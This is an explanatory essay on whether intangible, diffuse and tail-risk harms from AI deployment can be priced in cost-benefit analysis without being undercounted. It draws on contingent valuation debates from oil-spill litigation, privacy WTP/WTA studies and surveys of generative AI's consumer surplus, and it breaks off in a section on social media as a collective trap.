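# Can Intangible Harms from AI Deployment Be Priced Without Being Systematically Undercounted?

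## What does it mean to put a price on an AI harm?

Companies, insurers and governments often decide whether to use an AI system by weighing its expected gains against its expected losses, largely in money. Some losses, such as refunds and legal settlements, are already sums of money, but a loss of privacy or a small chance of disaster has no ready price. To monetise such a harm is to express it as a sum of money. Economists have several ways of doing this, all of them open to dispute.

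In October 2023 New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the chatbot wrongly told employers they could take a cut of workers' tips, landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops they could refuse cash. Mayor Eric Adams conceded that it was "wrong in some areas" but left it online, according to Fortune's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024). In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, was looking for savings to help close a $12 billion budget gap. He singled out the chatbot, calling it "functionally unusable" and saying it was costing around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February.

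The city spent half a million dollars, but that figure doesn't measure the harm the bad advice did to a waiter whose employer followed it, or to a family whom a landlord turned away. To price that harm, someone would have to find out how many such people there were and decide how much money their humiliation was worth.

Mamdani did not need the missing figure, since closing an unusable product that also costs money is an easy decision. With a popular and profitable chatbot, the decision can depend on the size of the harm. If estimates of unpriced harms tend to be too low, companies will release products that do more harm than good, and regulators will skip safeguards that were worth their cost. If the estimates tend to be too high, people will lose useful tools for no good reason.

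### Intangible, diffuse and rare harms

In economics, an intangible harm is one with no market price, such as lost privacy, dignity, trust or peace of mind. If a chatbot leaks a user's messages about an illness, the user cannot buy that privacy back. A diffuse harm is small for each person but spread over very many people. Checking a false answer may take one person only two minutes, but if ten million people do it, they spend about 330,000 hours in total. A tail risk is the risk of a rare event with far larger losses than usual, such as a criminal using a model to help make a biological weapon. A harm can fit more than one of these descriptions. For example, a small loss of privacy for every user of a product is both intangible and diffuse.

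*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes the costs that AI may impose on outsiders and why each is hard to measure. Privacy loss is hard to value and often stays hidden until someone misuses the data. Misinformation is hard to trace to any particular output or platform. The probability of a catastrophe is itself speculative.

Several groups classify AI harms differently. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sorts them by whether they can be observed. In its framework, a tangible harm is observable, verifiable and definitive, while an intangible harm cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. This is close to the economic sense of "intangible", which means having no market price, but the two differ in some cases. A death, for example, is observable but has no market price, though governments publish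 standard sums for it, which makes it much easier to enter in an account than a loss of dignity. CSET also separates harm that happened from harm that may happen, and notes that tangible harm yields more consistent data because it is easier to detect.

The choice of categories matters because a harm that has no category is unlikely to be priced later. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) draws on a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues to identify nine types of harm, from physical and financial to reputational, psychological and environmental. It also compares these types with eight other classifications. Six of them included physical harm, but three included loss of autonomy, meaning a person's ability to make decisions and control their own identity.

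Even a broad list of harm categories can miss diffuse harms because of how incidents are reported and scored. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a language model uses volunteer-submitted reports from a public database to rate incidents in 13 categories, at five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Since it scores one incident at a time, the tracker does not capture harms that build up across many events, a limit its makers acknowledge. The "negligible" level also includes incidents for which nobody reported any harm of that type, so the data do not distinguish unreported harm from no harm.

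### From harm to money

The price of a product does not reflect the full cost of the harm it causes, usually because of an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. The economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in 1920 using the example of factory smoke, which harms neighbours who are not part of the sale. Faivre and Cen give an AI case from Ohio, where a utility told households to expect electricity bills $27 higher in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, explains that when sellers do not bear such costs, the price is too low and people buy too much. The manual lists a separate failure for buyers who do not realise that a product is bad for them, which fits many chatbot harms better because the person who loses privacy is often the customer.

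Cost-benefit analysis tries to correct all this on paper by comparing the monetised gains and losses of a decision to everyone affected, including people who never bought the product. US federal agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. A policy passes the test if total gains exceed total losses. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the US environmental regulator, the EPA, explains that the winners could then in principle compensate the losers and still come out ahead. The test does not require them to do so, and the EPA warns that the test takes no account of who gains and who loses. People have long disputed whether the method is a fair way to treat harms that are hard to quantify.

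Economists price things that nobody sells by using the values of the people who would bear their loss. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would pay to obtain a good or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take to give up a good or bear a harm. A chatbot user might pay $2 a year to stop a company from reading old conversations but demand $20 to allow it. Income limits WTP but not WTA. Choosing between the measures also involves a judgement about who owns the conversations to begin with.

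Analysts prefer to infer such figures from behaviour. The UK government's manual gives the example of house prices, which can show how much extra buyers pay for nearby green space. When behaviour doesn't provide a figure, analysts use contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people what they would pay, or accept as compensation, in a described situation. The UK government allows such surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is unavailable, because answers are "often biased or inconsistent".

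Risks to life are priced using the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is calculated from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. In the EPA's example, each of 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 to cut their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. This would prevent one death in the group on average, so the VSL is $100 × 100,000, or $10 million. The name is misleading because nobody in the example has put a price on their own life or any particular person's. Official figures vary. The EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which analysts then update, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

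Expected loss is the standard tool for events that may or may not happen. It is the sum of each possible event's probability times its loss. A 1-in-100 chance of losing $1,000 plus a 1-in-10 chance of losing $50 gives an expected loss of $10 + $5 = $15. This figure is an average over many repetitions, and the loss in any single year may be as low as $0 or as high as $1,050.

Each of these tools needs a list of harms to work on. *AI for the People* (Fagan, Gong and Ulmer, 2026) proposes a four-step method for assessing the risks of AI that begins by listing them and ends by including them in the cost-benefit analysis. Fagan teaches the subject with an imaginary chatbot that decides who qualifies for help with housing (Harvard Magazine, *Harvard Lecturer Mark Fagan on Identifying AI Risks for Organizations*, 2026).

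### A chatbot with 10 million users

Another imaginary chatbot gives everyday advice on money, health and legal matters, and 10 million people use it for one year. All the numbers in this example are invented, and they are round to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Harm over the year | Arithmetic | Cost | Easy to see? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded money losses from bad advice | Sum of the claims | $2 million | Yes |
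| Deaths | 2 × $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Lost privacy and autonomy | 10 million users × $3 | $30 million | No |
| Chance of a very large failure | 1/1,000 × $50 billion | $50 million | No |
| **Total** | | **$102 million** | **$22 million of it** |

The line for deaths uses a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, below the Department of Transportation's current figure. Two deaths among 10 million users is a risk of 1 in 5 million per user, so the line implies that the average user would pay $2 to eliminate that risk.

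Only $22 million of the total, a little over a fifth, is easy to see, because financial losses and deaths are recorded, and deaths have an official value. The remaining $80 million depends on figures that somebody has to supply: the $3, the 1 in 1,000 and the $50 billion. If the chatbot brought benefits of $60 million, it would pass a cost-benefit test that counted only the visible harms but fail one that counted them all.

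### Counting too little and counting too much

Any estimate of that $3 will be somewhat wrong, and the error may be harmless. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, distinguishes random error, which makes repetitions of the same study give different answers, from systematic error, which makes them give the wrong answer on average. Suppose a survey of 200 users puts the privacy loss at $2.40 and a second survey puts it at $3.70. Larger samples would narrow the gap. But if both surveys went only to current users, they missed everyone who had quit over privacy, and a sample of a million would still be wrong in the same direction, with a smaller margin of error. Systematic undercounting is systematic error that makes estimates too low on average, so collecting more data of the same kind does not remove it.

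The simplest way to undercount is to omit a harm, which has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. The UK government's manual says that leaving risks to life out of an appraisal would treat human safety "as having zero value". Omitting privacy from the chatbot's account lowers the total to $72 million, though no one has argued that privacy is worthless.

A harm can also be listed but valued too low. The EPA's advisers considered whether people would pay more to avoid a death from cancer than an accidental death, partly out of dread. If they would, a value based on accidental deaths is too low for cancer deaths, even if it was measured carefully. Similarly, users who don't know what a company does with their messages might value their loss at $1 instead of the $3 they would say if they knew, lowering the total by $20 million.

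Cutting off the tail distorts the estimate more. If an analyst decides that no loss above $1 billion is realistic and caps the large failure there, its expected loss drops from $50 million to $1 million. Relying on historical records has a similar effect in practice, because 99 out of 100 ten-year records would contain no such failure. Unlike a cap, which can only lower the estimate, the average of a complete record is strictly speaking unbiased, because the one record in 100 that includes the failure would show an enormous loss.

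The last kind of undercount comes from measuring the wrong party's loss. Suppose the chatbot's owner is a company worth $5 billion. Its shareholders can lose no more than that, so for them the 1-in-1,000 failure has an expected cost of at most $5 million. The other $45 million in expected cost falls on everyone else. Both figures may be accurate, but a cost-benefit analysis needs their sum.

Harms can just as easily be overcounted. Survey respondents know they won't have to pay the amount they name, and if they say $9 when they would actually pay $3, the privacy line rises to $90 million. Double counting is harder to spot. If $1 of each user's $3 reflects worry about the large failure, then $10 million of that failure is counted twice. Classifications of harm make this more likely because one incident can belong under several headings. MIT warns that its counts overlap for that reason, and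 Abercrombie and colleagues list damage to one person's health and damage to public health as separate harms, though the two may well occur together. Faivre and Cen raise a similar problem for taxes, where a charge on AI's environmental costs could duplicate an existing green tax.

Vivid but unlikely scenarios can inflate a total the most. An analyst who has just read an account of an AI disaster might put the chance of the large failure at 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, and no single year's records would reveal the mistake. The expected loss would rise from $50 million to $500 million and the total to $552 million, enough to outweigh every undercount described above. Faivre and Cen observe that AI developers often gain from saying that their models are more powerful than others, and those claims, like critics' warnings, can feed the fear of catastrophe.

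## Can surveys price harms that nobody buys or sells?

Someone has to estimate the $3 that each user of the imaginary chatbot loses in privacy and autonomy. Nobody buys or sells that loss, and users who never find out what happened to their messages don't change their behaviour in ways that would reveal its value. Analysts can still ask users to put a dollar value on it, using contingent valuation surveys. Economists have argued for more than thirty years about whether the answers mean anything. Much of the argument has been about oil spills, because governments and companies had billions of dollars at stake.

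### How the method works

In April 2010 a BP well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, releasing 134 million gallons of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) reports that economists and survey researchers began work for the Gulf's public trustees the following month on what one of them, Richard Carson, calls the biggest research project ever done in environmental economics. Interviewers questioned 3,656 American adults face to face.

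According to Conversable Economist's *Contingent Valuation and the Deepwater Horizon Spill* (2018), interviewers first told respondents what the Gulf was like before the accident, what caused the accident and what it damaged. They then told respondents to expect another spill within 15 years and described a programme that would prevent it from causing the same damage.

The next element was the means of payment, a one-time tax on every household. A tax works better than a donation because nobody can avoid it, whereas people who want a cause to succeed have a reason to promise a generous donation and then let others pay.

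Finally, each respondent voted for or against the programme at a single price, which the researchers picked at random from five amounts. A yes at $65 means the household's willingness to pay (WTP) is at least $65, and a no means it is less. Voting at a stated price is easier than inventing a figure, and it resembles a ballot on a local tax. The researchers also varied the damage they described. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and others heard about those injuries plus harm to dolphins, corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles.

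| Share voting yes at a tax of | $15 | $65 | $135 | $265 | $435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller set of injuries | 52.2% | 43.5% | 35.6% | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| Larger set of injuries | 57.7% | 48.8% | 38.0% | 34.6% | 28.1% |

Analysts turn votes like these into a price by fitting a curve. A common one is

Pr(yes) = Λ(α + β ln p)

where p is the tax, ln is the natural logarithm, and Λ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant α sets the general level of support, and β, which is negative, sets how fast support falls as the price rises. Half of the respondents vote yes where the bracket equals zero, because Λ(0) = 1/2. At that point ln p = −α/β, so the median WTP is exp(−α/β). For the larger set of injuries, a simple fit gives α ≈ 1.37 and β ≈ −0.37, and a median of about $41.

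The median is the tax at which the vote would split evenly. A cost-benefit analysis needs the total that all households would pay, which requires the mean. The mean of this curve is infinite here because β lies between −1 and 0, so support falls too slowly at high prices. The Deepwater Horizon team therefore calculated a lower bound on the mean directly from the votes: 57.7% of households would pay at least $15, 48.8% would pay at least another $50, and so on up to $435. Adding these steps gives about $152, and the team's published figure was $153. Multiplying by 112.6 million households produced the headline estimate of $17.2 billion. With the $41 median, the total would have been about $4.6 billion.

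Even the lower bound depends on which prices the researchers test. More than a quarter of respondents still said yes at $435. Had the team also tested $1,000 and found 20% in favour, the mean would have risen by 0.2 × $565, or $113. Parsons and Myers (2016), in *Fat tails and truncated bids in contingent valuation*, show that long tails of yes votes at high prices cause problems for lower-bound methods as well as for fitted curves. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows that the random assignment of prices to questionnaires can by itself change the result.

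### From the Exxon Valdez to Deepwater Horizon

Contingent valuation had existed for decades before the Exxon Valdez oil spill made it notorious. In March 1989 the tanker ran aground in Alaska and spilled more than 250,000 barrels of crude oil along 1,300 miles of shoreline (Kling, Phaneuf and Zhao, 2012, *From Exxon to BP*). Few Americans would ever visit that coast, and one estimate, by economists including Jerry Hausman, put the direct loss from cancelled recreation in the area at $4 million. The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey, which found that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill.

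The difference is almost entirely what economists call passive use value, the value people place on something they never expect to use. Chatbots can cause such losses. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still object to a company reading lonely teenagers' confessions, and a survey of only users would miss that objection.

According to Carson's *Contingent Valuation* (2012), Exxon saw the survey's results and settled for roughly $3 billion, about $1 billion of it for damage to natural resources. The company also held a conference to present research it had sponsored for the case, which concluded that the method was unreliable. The US government then convened a panel under Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates in economics. In its *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993), the panel found several of the criticisms "particularly compelling". It still concluded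 that well-conducted surveys could give courts a reliable starting point for assessing damages, and it issued guidelines for running them.

The Deepwater Horizon survey followed this tradition and produced a similar contrast. Researchers from NC State University valued each lost day of coastal recreation at about $42 and the total loss at $661 million, a twenty-sixth of the survey's figure. BP settled in 2016 for $20.8 billion. Conversable Economist raises the possibility that the survey's design was biased towards the sort of number the legal process was likely to produce. But only $8.8 billion of the settlement was for damage to natural resources, so the survey's figure matches the settlement less closely than it appears to. The match is therefore weak evidence both for the survey's accuracy and for the suspected bias.

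Leading experts on contingent valuation still disagree about whether to use it at all. Carson, who worked on both oil-spill surveys, argues that regulators value a loss even when they refuse to estimate it, because omitting the loss counts it as zero and banning the activity outright treats it as limitless. Hausman (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, replies that many respondents have no stable preferences to report and are "essentially inventing their answers on the fly". The OECD quotes him as saying that no number is better than one from contingent valuation, and notes that he would rather have experts set the values. Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013), in *From Hopeless to Curious?*, answer his arguments one by one but say that the debate remains open. Hausman's case rests on three problems, and each can push the price of an AI harm in a different direction.

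### When the price barely grows with the harm

William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Shoppers who were told about 2,000 birds offered about $80 on average, those told about 20,000 offered $78, and those told about 200,000 offered $88. Economists use the term scope insensitivity when answers barely change with the size of the harm. Daniel Kahneman had earlier found that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up those in one region.

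A sceptic concludes that respondents have a rough sum in mind for good causes and offer it whatever they are asked. Carson objects that the bird questionnaires were misleading because they also described the share of the bird population at stake, as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Anyone who cared about the population's survival, as an ecologist might, had little reason to distinguish between these. When Michael Hanemann repeated the study with 1% and 10% of the population, people offered noticeably more for the 10%. Carson also reviewed 30 tests in which people asked about a larger good bid significantly more than a separate group asked about a smaller one. In two of the most careful tests, on pollution off Los Angeles and on an Australian conservation zone, willingness to pay almost doubled.

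That refutes the claim that all such surveys are insensitive to scope, but it doesn't settle how much the price should rise. Basic theory implies only that preventing more damage should not be worth less. In the Deepwater Horizon survey, adding dolphins, corals, turtles and the rest to the list of damage prevented raised mean willingness to pay from $136 to $153, or 12.5%. The difference is about 1.8 times its standard error, so the survey passed its scope test narrowly. It is unclear whether 12.5% is too little. Respondents may have cared mostly about the marshes and birds, or they may have barely noticed the longer list, and their votes are consistent with both explanations.

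Carson concedes that scope insensitivity persists in two situations, and both are common with AI. First, people often misunderstand low-probability risks, both in surveys and in real decisions about insurance. The chatbot's users might well say they would pay the same amount to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a very large failure as a 1-in-100,000 chance. Second, people struggle to give separate values to the parts of a programme with many effects, such as a safeguard that protects privacy, reduces bad advice and prevents manipulation.

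Whether surveys price harm too high or too low depends on how analysts divide the question. If willingness to pay hardly changes with the size of a harm, surveys will overprice small harms and underprice enormous ones. Adding up answers about separate small harms is especially risky. Arrow and colleagues doubted that the average household would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent each conceivable kind of environmental damage, since the total could exceed its income. Suppose that nine groups of chatbot users each considered one of the nine types of harm listed by Abercrombie and colleagues, and each group offered $3 per user. Adding the answers would give $27 per user, or $270 million for 10 million users, although nobody had agreed to pay $27.

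### What people say and what they pay

Hypothetical bias is the gap between the value people state in a survey and the value they reveal when the choice is real. Most economists expect it to inflate answers, because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. The early evidence that Arrow and colleagues reviewed mostly supported this. Norwegians said they would pay more to join an environmental organisation than they later paid. In Montana, more people offered money to protect river flows when the contribution was hypothetical, though those who actually donated gave about as much as the others had promised. A survey about strawberries overestimated demand by as much as 50%.

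The size of the bias varies widely. Carson cites a review of experiments in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real willingness to pay was 1.35, with a few very large outliers. He questions whether these experiments tell us much about a good survey, because researchers repeatedly told the hypothetical group that their answers would affect nothing. In a review of 83 studies, Carson and his co-authors compared contingent valuation with estimates based on behaviour, such as travel costs and house prices, and found that the survey values were lower, averaging 0.89 times the behavioural estimates. That average needs some caution, because published ratios tended to be either close to one or very large, which suggests that researchers on each side had reported the results they expected. The comparisons also cover only goods that affect behaviour in some measurable way, which excludes the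 AI harms that are hardest to price.

The Total Value Team's *A Behavioral Model of Voting in Contingent Markets* (2016), a memo by the researchers behind the Deepwater Horizon survey, offers a way to think about when talk becomes cheap. Suppose that preventing a harm is worth V to a respondent, that the act of voting yes gives a pleasant feeling worth E, and that the vote has a probability P of affecting the outcome. The respondent will then vote yes at any price up to

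V + E/P

If privacy is worth $3 to a respondent, the pleasant feeling (E) is worth one cent and the vote has a 1-in-1,000 chance of mattering (P), the respondent will accept a price of up to $3 + $0.01/0.001 = $13. If the vote is certain to count, the same person will accept only $3.01. The team points out that stated values in experiments mostly don't rise as P falls, which implies that E is small. However, the team was defending its own survey, and the argument assumes that E doesn't depend on the price or on P. By this formula, even a small E could inflate the answers to AI companies' surveys, because a pop-up questionnaire that nobody expects to change anything has a P close to zero.

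The bias can also run the other way. Lee (2023), in *Cheap Talk with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people whether they would give $5 they had earned in an experiment to children with cancer. When the question was hypothetical, 61.3% said yes, but only 29.7% did when the money was real, so people overstated their generosity. He asked another group how much they would need to be paid to give up Facebook for a week. The median was $4.94 in the hypothetical version and $15.61 when some participants would really have to do it. About $4 of the real figure appears to reflect the nuisance of having their accounts monitored, but the rest is still more than twice the hypothetical amount, so people understated how much they would miss something they used every day.

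Users of a product may also answer strategically. Carson notes that surveys about new products tend to overpredict sales, because saying yes makes the product more likely to appear without committing anyone to buy it. For a product already on the market, people tend to understate their willingness to buy, hoping for a lower price. A chatbot company's survey about a paid privacy plan could therefore overestimate demand before the launch and underestimate it a year later.

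### Paying to keep and being paid to lose

Even if analysts knew which way hypothetical bias runs, they would still have to choose between asking what users would pay to keep their privacy and asking what they would accept to lose it. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, asked 2,416 Americans both kinds of question. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to maintain data privacy but would demand $80 a month to allow access to personal data. That is a ratio of 16 to 1, whereas the ratio of willingness to accept (WTA) to WTP is often only about 2 to 1. Respondents demanded even more when prompted to think of health information, which users often give to chatbots.

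Other studies of privacy find the same pattern. Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) found that people's average willingness to accept money for releasing personal data was "dramatically higher" than their average willingness to pay to protect it. Both figures came from survey answers, but *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013) reports a field experiment in which values still differed markedly depending on whether people considered selling private information or paying to protect it. The order of the questions also affected the values.

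Hausman sees gaps between willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) as a standing reason to distrust the method. Carson replies that theory predicts them. When a product's price changes a little, shoppers can adjust what they buy, so WTP and WTA stay close together. When a company imposes a loss on everyone and no good substitute exists, the sum that would compensate people can far exceed what they can afford to pay. A second reason for the gaps is psychological, as people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A review of earlier studies found similar gaps in hypothetical and real choices, so bad survey design can't be the whole explanation.

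Knetsch (1994), in *Environmental Valuation*, argues that the right measure of a loss is the sum people require as compensation, known as willingness to accept (WTA). Doshi, in *Making the Sale on Contingent Valuation*, likewise calls the standard preference for willingness to pay (WTP) misplaced in many cases, particularly in calculating environmental damages. Arrow and colleagues agreed that WTA was correct in principle for damage that has already happened, but described WTP as the conservative choice because researchers feared unrealistically high answers to questions about compensation. By using WTP for such damage, analysts have knowingly accepted a source of systematic undercounting.

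WTA figures, though, can add up to implausible totals. If a person shares data with 50 companies and demands $80 a month from each, the total is $48,000 a year, which few people could believe is the true cost of ordinary data collection. Winegar and Sunstein asked about data privacy in general, so an analyst who attributed the full $80 to a single chatbot would overcount. Knetsch himself doubts that answers to contingent valuation questions measure economic value at all, so he argues for WTA without endorsing survey figures for it.

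### People who refuse or distrust the question

Some people won't name a price. *Measuring Lay Reactions to Personal Data Markets* reports that many refused to price personal data, even after choosing to see what it would sell for, and that offering them a share of the profits did not make them more willing. Analysts have no neutral way to count these refusals, because excluding them leaves out the people who may care most, while treating each one as an infinite price makes the total infinite.

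Others give a price of zero because they don't believe the promise. Survey researchers commonly classify these as protest responses and drop them, or correct them with a rule of thumb. Sun, in *Shaded Truth under Consequential Risk*, argues that they can be perfectly rational. A respondent who thinks a survey will influence policy, but doubts that the policy will work, should state

WTP if it surely works × perceived chance that it works

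assuming the respondent is neutral about risk. If a chatbot user would pay $3 for a guarantee of privacy but sees only a one-in-three chance that the company will honour it, the rational answer is $1. The analyst who reads that $1 as the value of privacy undercounts the loss by two-thirds.

Sun proposes pairing the survey with an experiment that controls people's doubts, so that analysts can separate those doubts from the value people place on privacy. Analysts need the $3 figure to price the harm of losing privacy, but the $1 figure is about right for deciding whether to buy a safeguard that really does fail two times in three. Correcting for distrust can also overstate the harm if people who don't care about privacy give distrust as a respectable excuse.

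Distrust is hard to avoid in any survey about AI. A public agency that proposes a tax can at least show people a plan and make them pay. Few chatbot users can check whether a company has deleted a conversation, and that company may also be running the survey.

### An experiment with AI and leaked data

Few surveys directly price an AI harm. In 2023 Lee knew of only a few studies of willingness to pay for any aspect of AI, and these covered specific designs and relied mainly on hypothetical answers. His own survey valued the benefits of a dozen AI-powered services at $189.1 billion a year in the United States. A recent experiment comes closer to pricing a harm. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people chose between a standard basket of products and one personalised by an AI system, with real money at stake (50 coins to the dollar).

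The standard basket paid 20 coins and the personalised one paid 35, but choosing the AI created a risk that the participant's data would leak to a pricing algorithm, which would then charge 30 coins more in a later purchase. Some participants knew that the probability of a leak was exactly 30%. Others knew only that it lay between 10% and 50%, which economists call ambiguity.

The researchers gave a third of the participants a neutral version to separate dislike of a leak from dislike of losing money. These participants also shared data, but a lottery rather than a leak decided whether they paid the extra 30 coins. The others risked a leak of either their preferences, such as their attitude to risk, or their gender, age and income range.

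When participants knew the risk was 30%, about half chose the AI in every version, so the threat of a leak made no detectable difference. When the risk was ambiguous, 56% chose the AI in the neutral version, compared with 42% when their preferences might be leaked and 34% when their personal details might be leaked.

The arithmetic helps explain the contrast. At a 30% risk, the AI basket was worth 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, 6 more than the standard one. A participant who cared only about average earnings and privacy would refuse it only if the privacy loss felt worse than losing 6 coins, or 12 cents. Under ambiguity, a pessimist who assumed a 50% risk would value the AI basket at 35 − 15 = 20 coins, the same as the standard one, so even a slight dislike of leaks would tip the decision. The experiment therefore shows that some people suffer a harm beyond the lost money, but it doesn't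 measure how large that harm is in money. The result under known risk doesn't show that the harm is zero. Participants facing a leak reported much stronger feelings of betrayal than those facing the lottery.

The researchers also invited bids for a label that would guarantee no leak in a second round. People who had chosen the AI bid 17.7 coins on average, more than the 15 coins the label could be worth in money, and those who had not chosen it bid 13.6. This is weaker evidence of strong demand for verified privacy than Erlei and colleagues take it to be, because participants in the neutral version, who were buying protection from a lottery, bid about as much. Bids could also range only from 0 to 30 coins, so random bids would have averaged 15. Better evidence of a privacy harm came after the researchers revealed the outcomes. Participants who learned of a leak raised their bids by about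 3 coins, or 6 cents, whereas those who had lost the lottery did not raise theirs.

These sums are small because of how the experiment was set up, and they are a poor guide to what a real leak is worth. No person saw the data, the harm was a known price rise, and everybody had to share their information from the start, so the experiment could not capture the discomfort of sharing it. The researchers expect stronger reactions where other people see the data. Their main finding matters more for surveys than the sums do, because it shows that the same person may accept a leak with a known probability and avoid one with a vague probability. Real users face vague probabilities, so a questionnaire that states "a 30% chance" may find less harm than they feel.

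### What the chatbot's survey would say

Suppose the company behind the imaginary chatbot runs a careful survey and finds a mean WTP of $1 per user to avoid a year's loss of privacy, and a mean WTA of $5. With 10 million users, the diffuse harm costs $10 million by WTP and $50 million by WTA. The original account's estimate of $3 per user, or $30 million in total, lies between the two. If the gap were as wide as the one Winegar and Sunstein found, a WTP of $1 would correspond to a WTA of $16, and the higher total would be $160 million.

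In the full account, using $5 instead of $1 raises the total from $82 million to $122 million. Both totals exceed the chatbot's $60 million in benefits, so the decision stays the same. But many analysts would leave out the chance of a very large failure and count only the $22 million in recorded losses and deaths, plus whatever the survey adds. Their total would be $32 million if the company asked users what they would pay, so the chatbot would pass, and $72 million if it asked what they would accept, so the chatbot would fail.

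## Are the benefits of AI valued more fully than its harms?

The $60 million in benefits in the imaginary chatbot's account needs as much scrutiny as the harms. Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so revenue is a poor measure of what users gain. Economists instead estimate the gain with surveys much like those they use to value the damage from oil spills. One team estimated it at $172 billion a year for the United States. There is no comparable total for the harms, so a comparison in money may include most of the benefits but only some of the harms.

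### A month without AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for one month in exchange for money. Each person saw one offer, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. The answers show willingness to accept (WTA), which the researchers consider the right measure for something people already have. The survey ran in July 2025, with 1,491 usable responses, and again in March 2026, with 1,908.

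| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean WTA per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median WTA per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Adult users | 98.78 million | 115.33 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Consumer surplus is the value that users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. For generative AI in March 2026, the annual total is 115.33 million users × $124.50 per month × 12 months = $172.3 billion. In *What is generative AI worth?* (2026), the Stanford Digital Economy Lab team updates its March estimate to $183 billion by July. The growth came from new users, as the average valuation fell slightly.

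The mean is almost eleven times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. Half of users would give it up for a month for about $11, but 12% refused even $500. Counting each refuser at $500 adds 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the mean, so these 12% account for almost half of the measured value. If every user had the median valuation, the total would be only $15.9 billion.

The $500 cap lowers the total, because someone who would demand $5,000 is counted as demanding $500. The researchers call this conservative, but the choice of cap also largely determines the result. They fitted the same kind of curve as the one for oil-spill votes, Λ(α + β ln p), where p is now the payment offered and β is positive because more people accept larger offers. Setting α ≈ −1.0 and β ≈ 0.41 reproduces the published mean and median. On that curve, a $200 cap would give a total of about $89 billion and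 a $1,000 cap about $279 billion. With no cap, the mean would be infinite. The curve also implies that about 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did, so it may overstate how many would demand more than that.

A refusal is hard to interpret. A programmer who relies on AI at work may need more than $500 to go without it, while someone else may refuse because the offer is hypothetical. Answers to hypothetical offers can also be too low, as they were when Lee asked people about giving up Facebook.

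Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say the $172 billion leaves out some of AI's effects on welfare, including producers' gains and externalities. They also mention digital addiction, the loss or gain of expertise and changes in the rate of scientific discovery. The survey may count addiction as a benefit, because someone who can't stop using a chatbot will demand more money to give it up. There is some evidence that addiction matters for other technology. The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026) cites an estimate by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song that addiction drives about a third of social media use.

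### People outside the survey

The questionnaire ended for anyone who had never used generative AI, and the final multiplication covers only users. The 44% of working-age adults who don't use AI therefore add zero to the total, however AI affects them. Users can't report a loss either, because every offer is a positive sum and the curve allows only positive values.

People who don't use AI can still bear its costs, such as the higher electricity bills in Ohio. They may also live near a data centre. *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports that 61% of Americans now oppose having one built near them, up 12 points in four months. A waiter who loses tips because of a chatbot's bad advice may not use AI either. Even a waiter who does would leave the lost tips out of an answer about giving up AI for a month, since doing so wouldn't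 bring them back.

A survey of individuals can also miss a harm that they suffer collectively. MIT Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) describes how people have more reason to learn when they belong to a large, well-connected community of learners. If good AI leads people to cut back sharply on their own learning, the knowledge they share may erode. But a user deciding whether to give up AI for a month in exchange for $50 has little reason to consider this loss, because one person's month makes almost no difference to what everyone else knows. The survey total would therefore omit the loss even if all 115 million users answered perfectly.

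### Social media as a collective trap

Leaving out the effects on non-users can make a loss look like a gain. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this in 2023 on more than 1,000 American college students, with real money at stake. They first asked how much money students would require to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. This is the standard measure of consumer surplus, which the AI survey also uses. They then repeated the question, telling students to assume that the other participating students had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or require, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to deactivate together.

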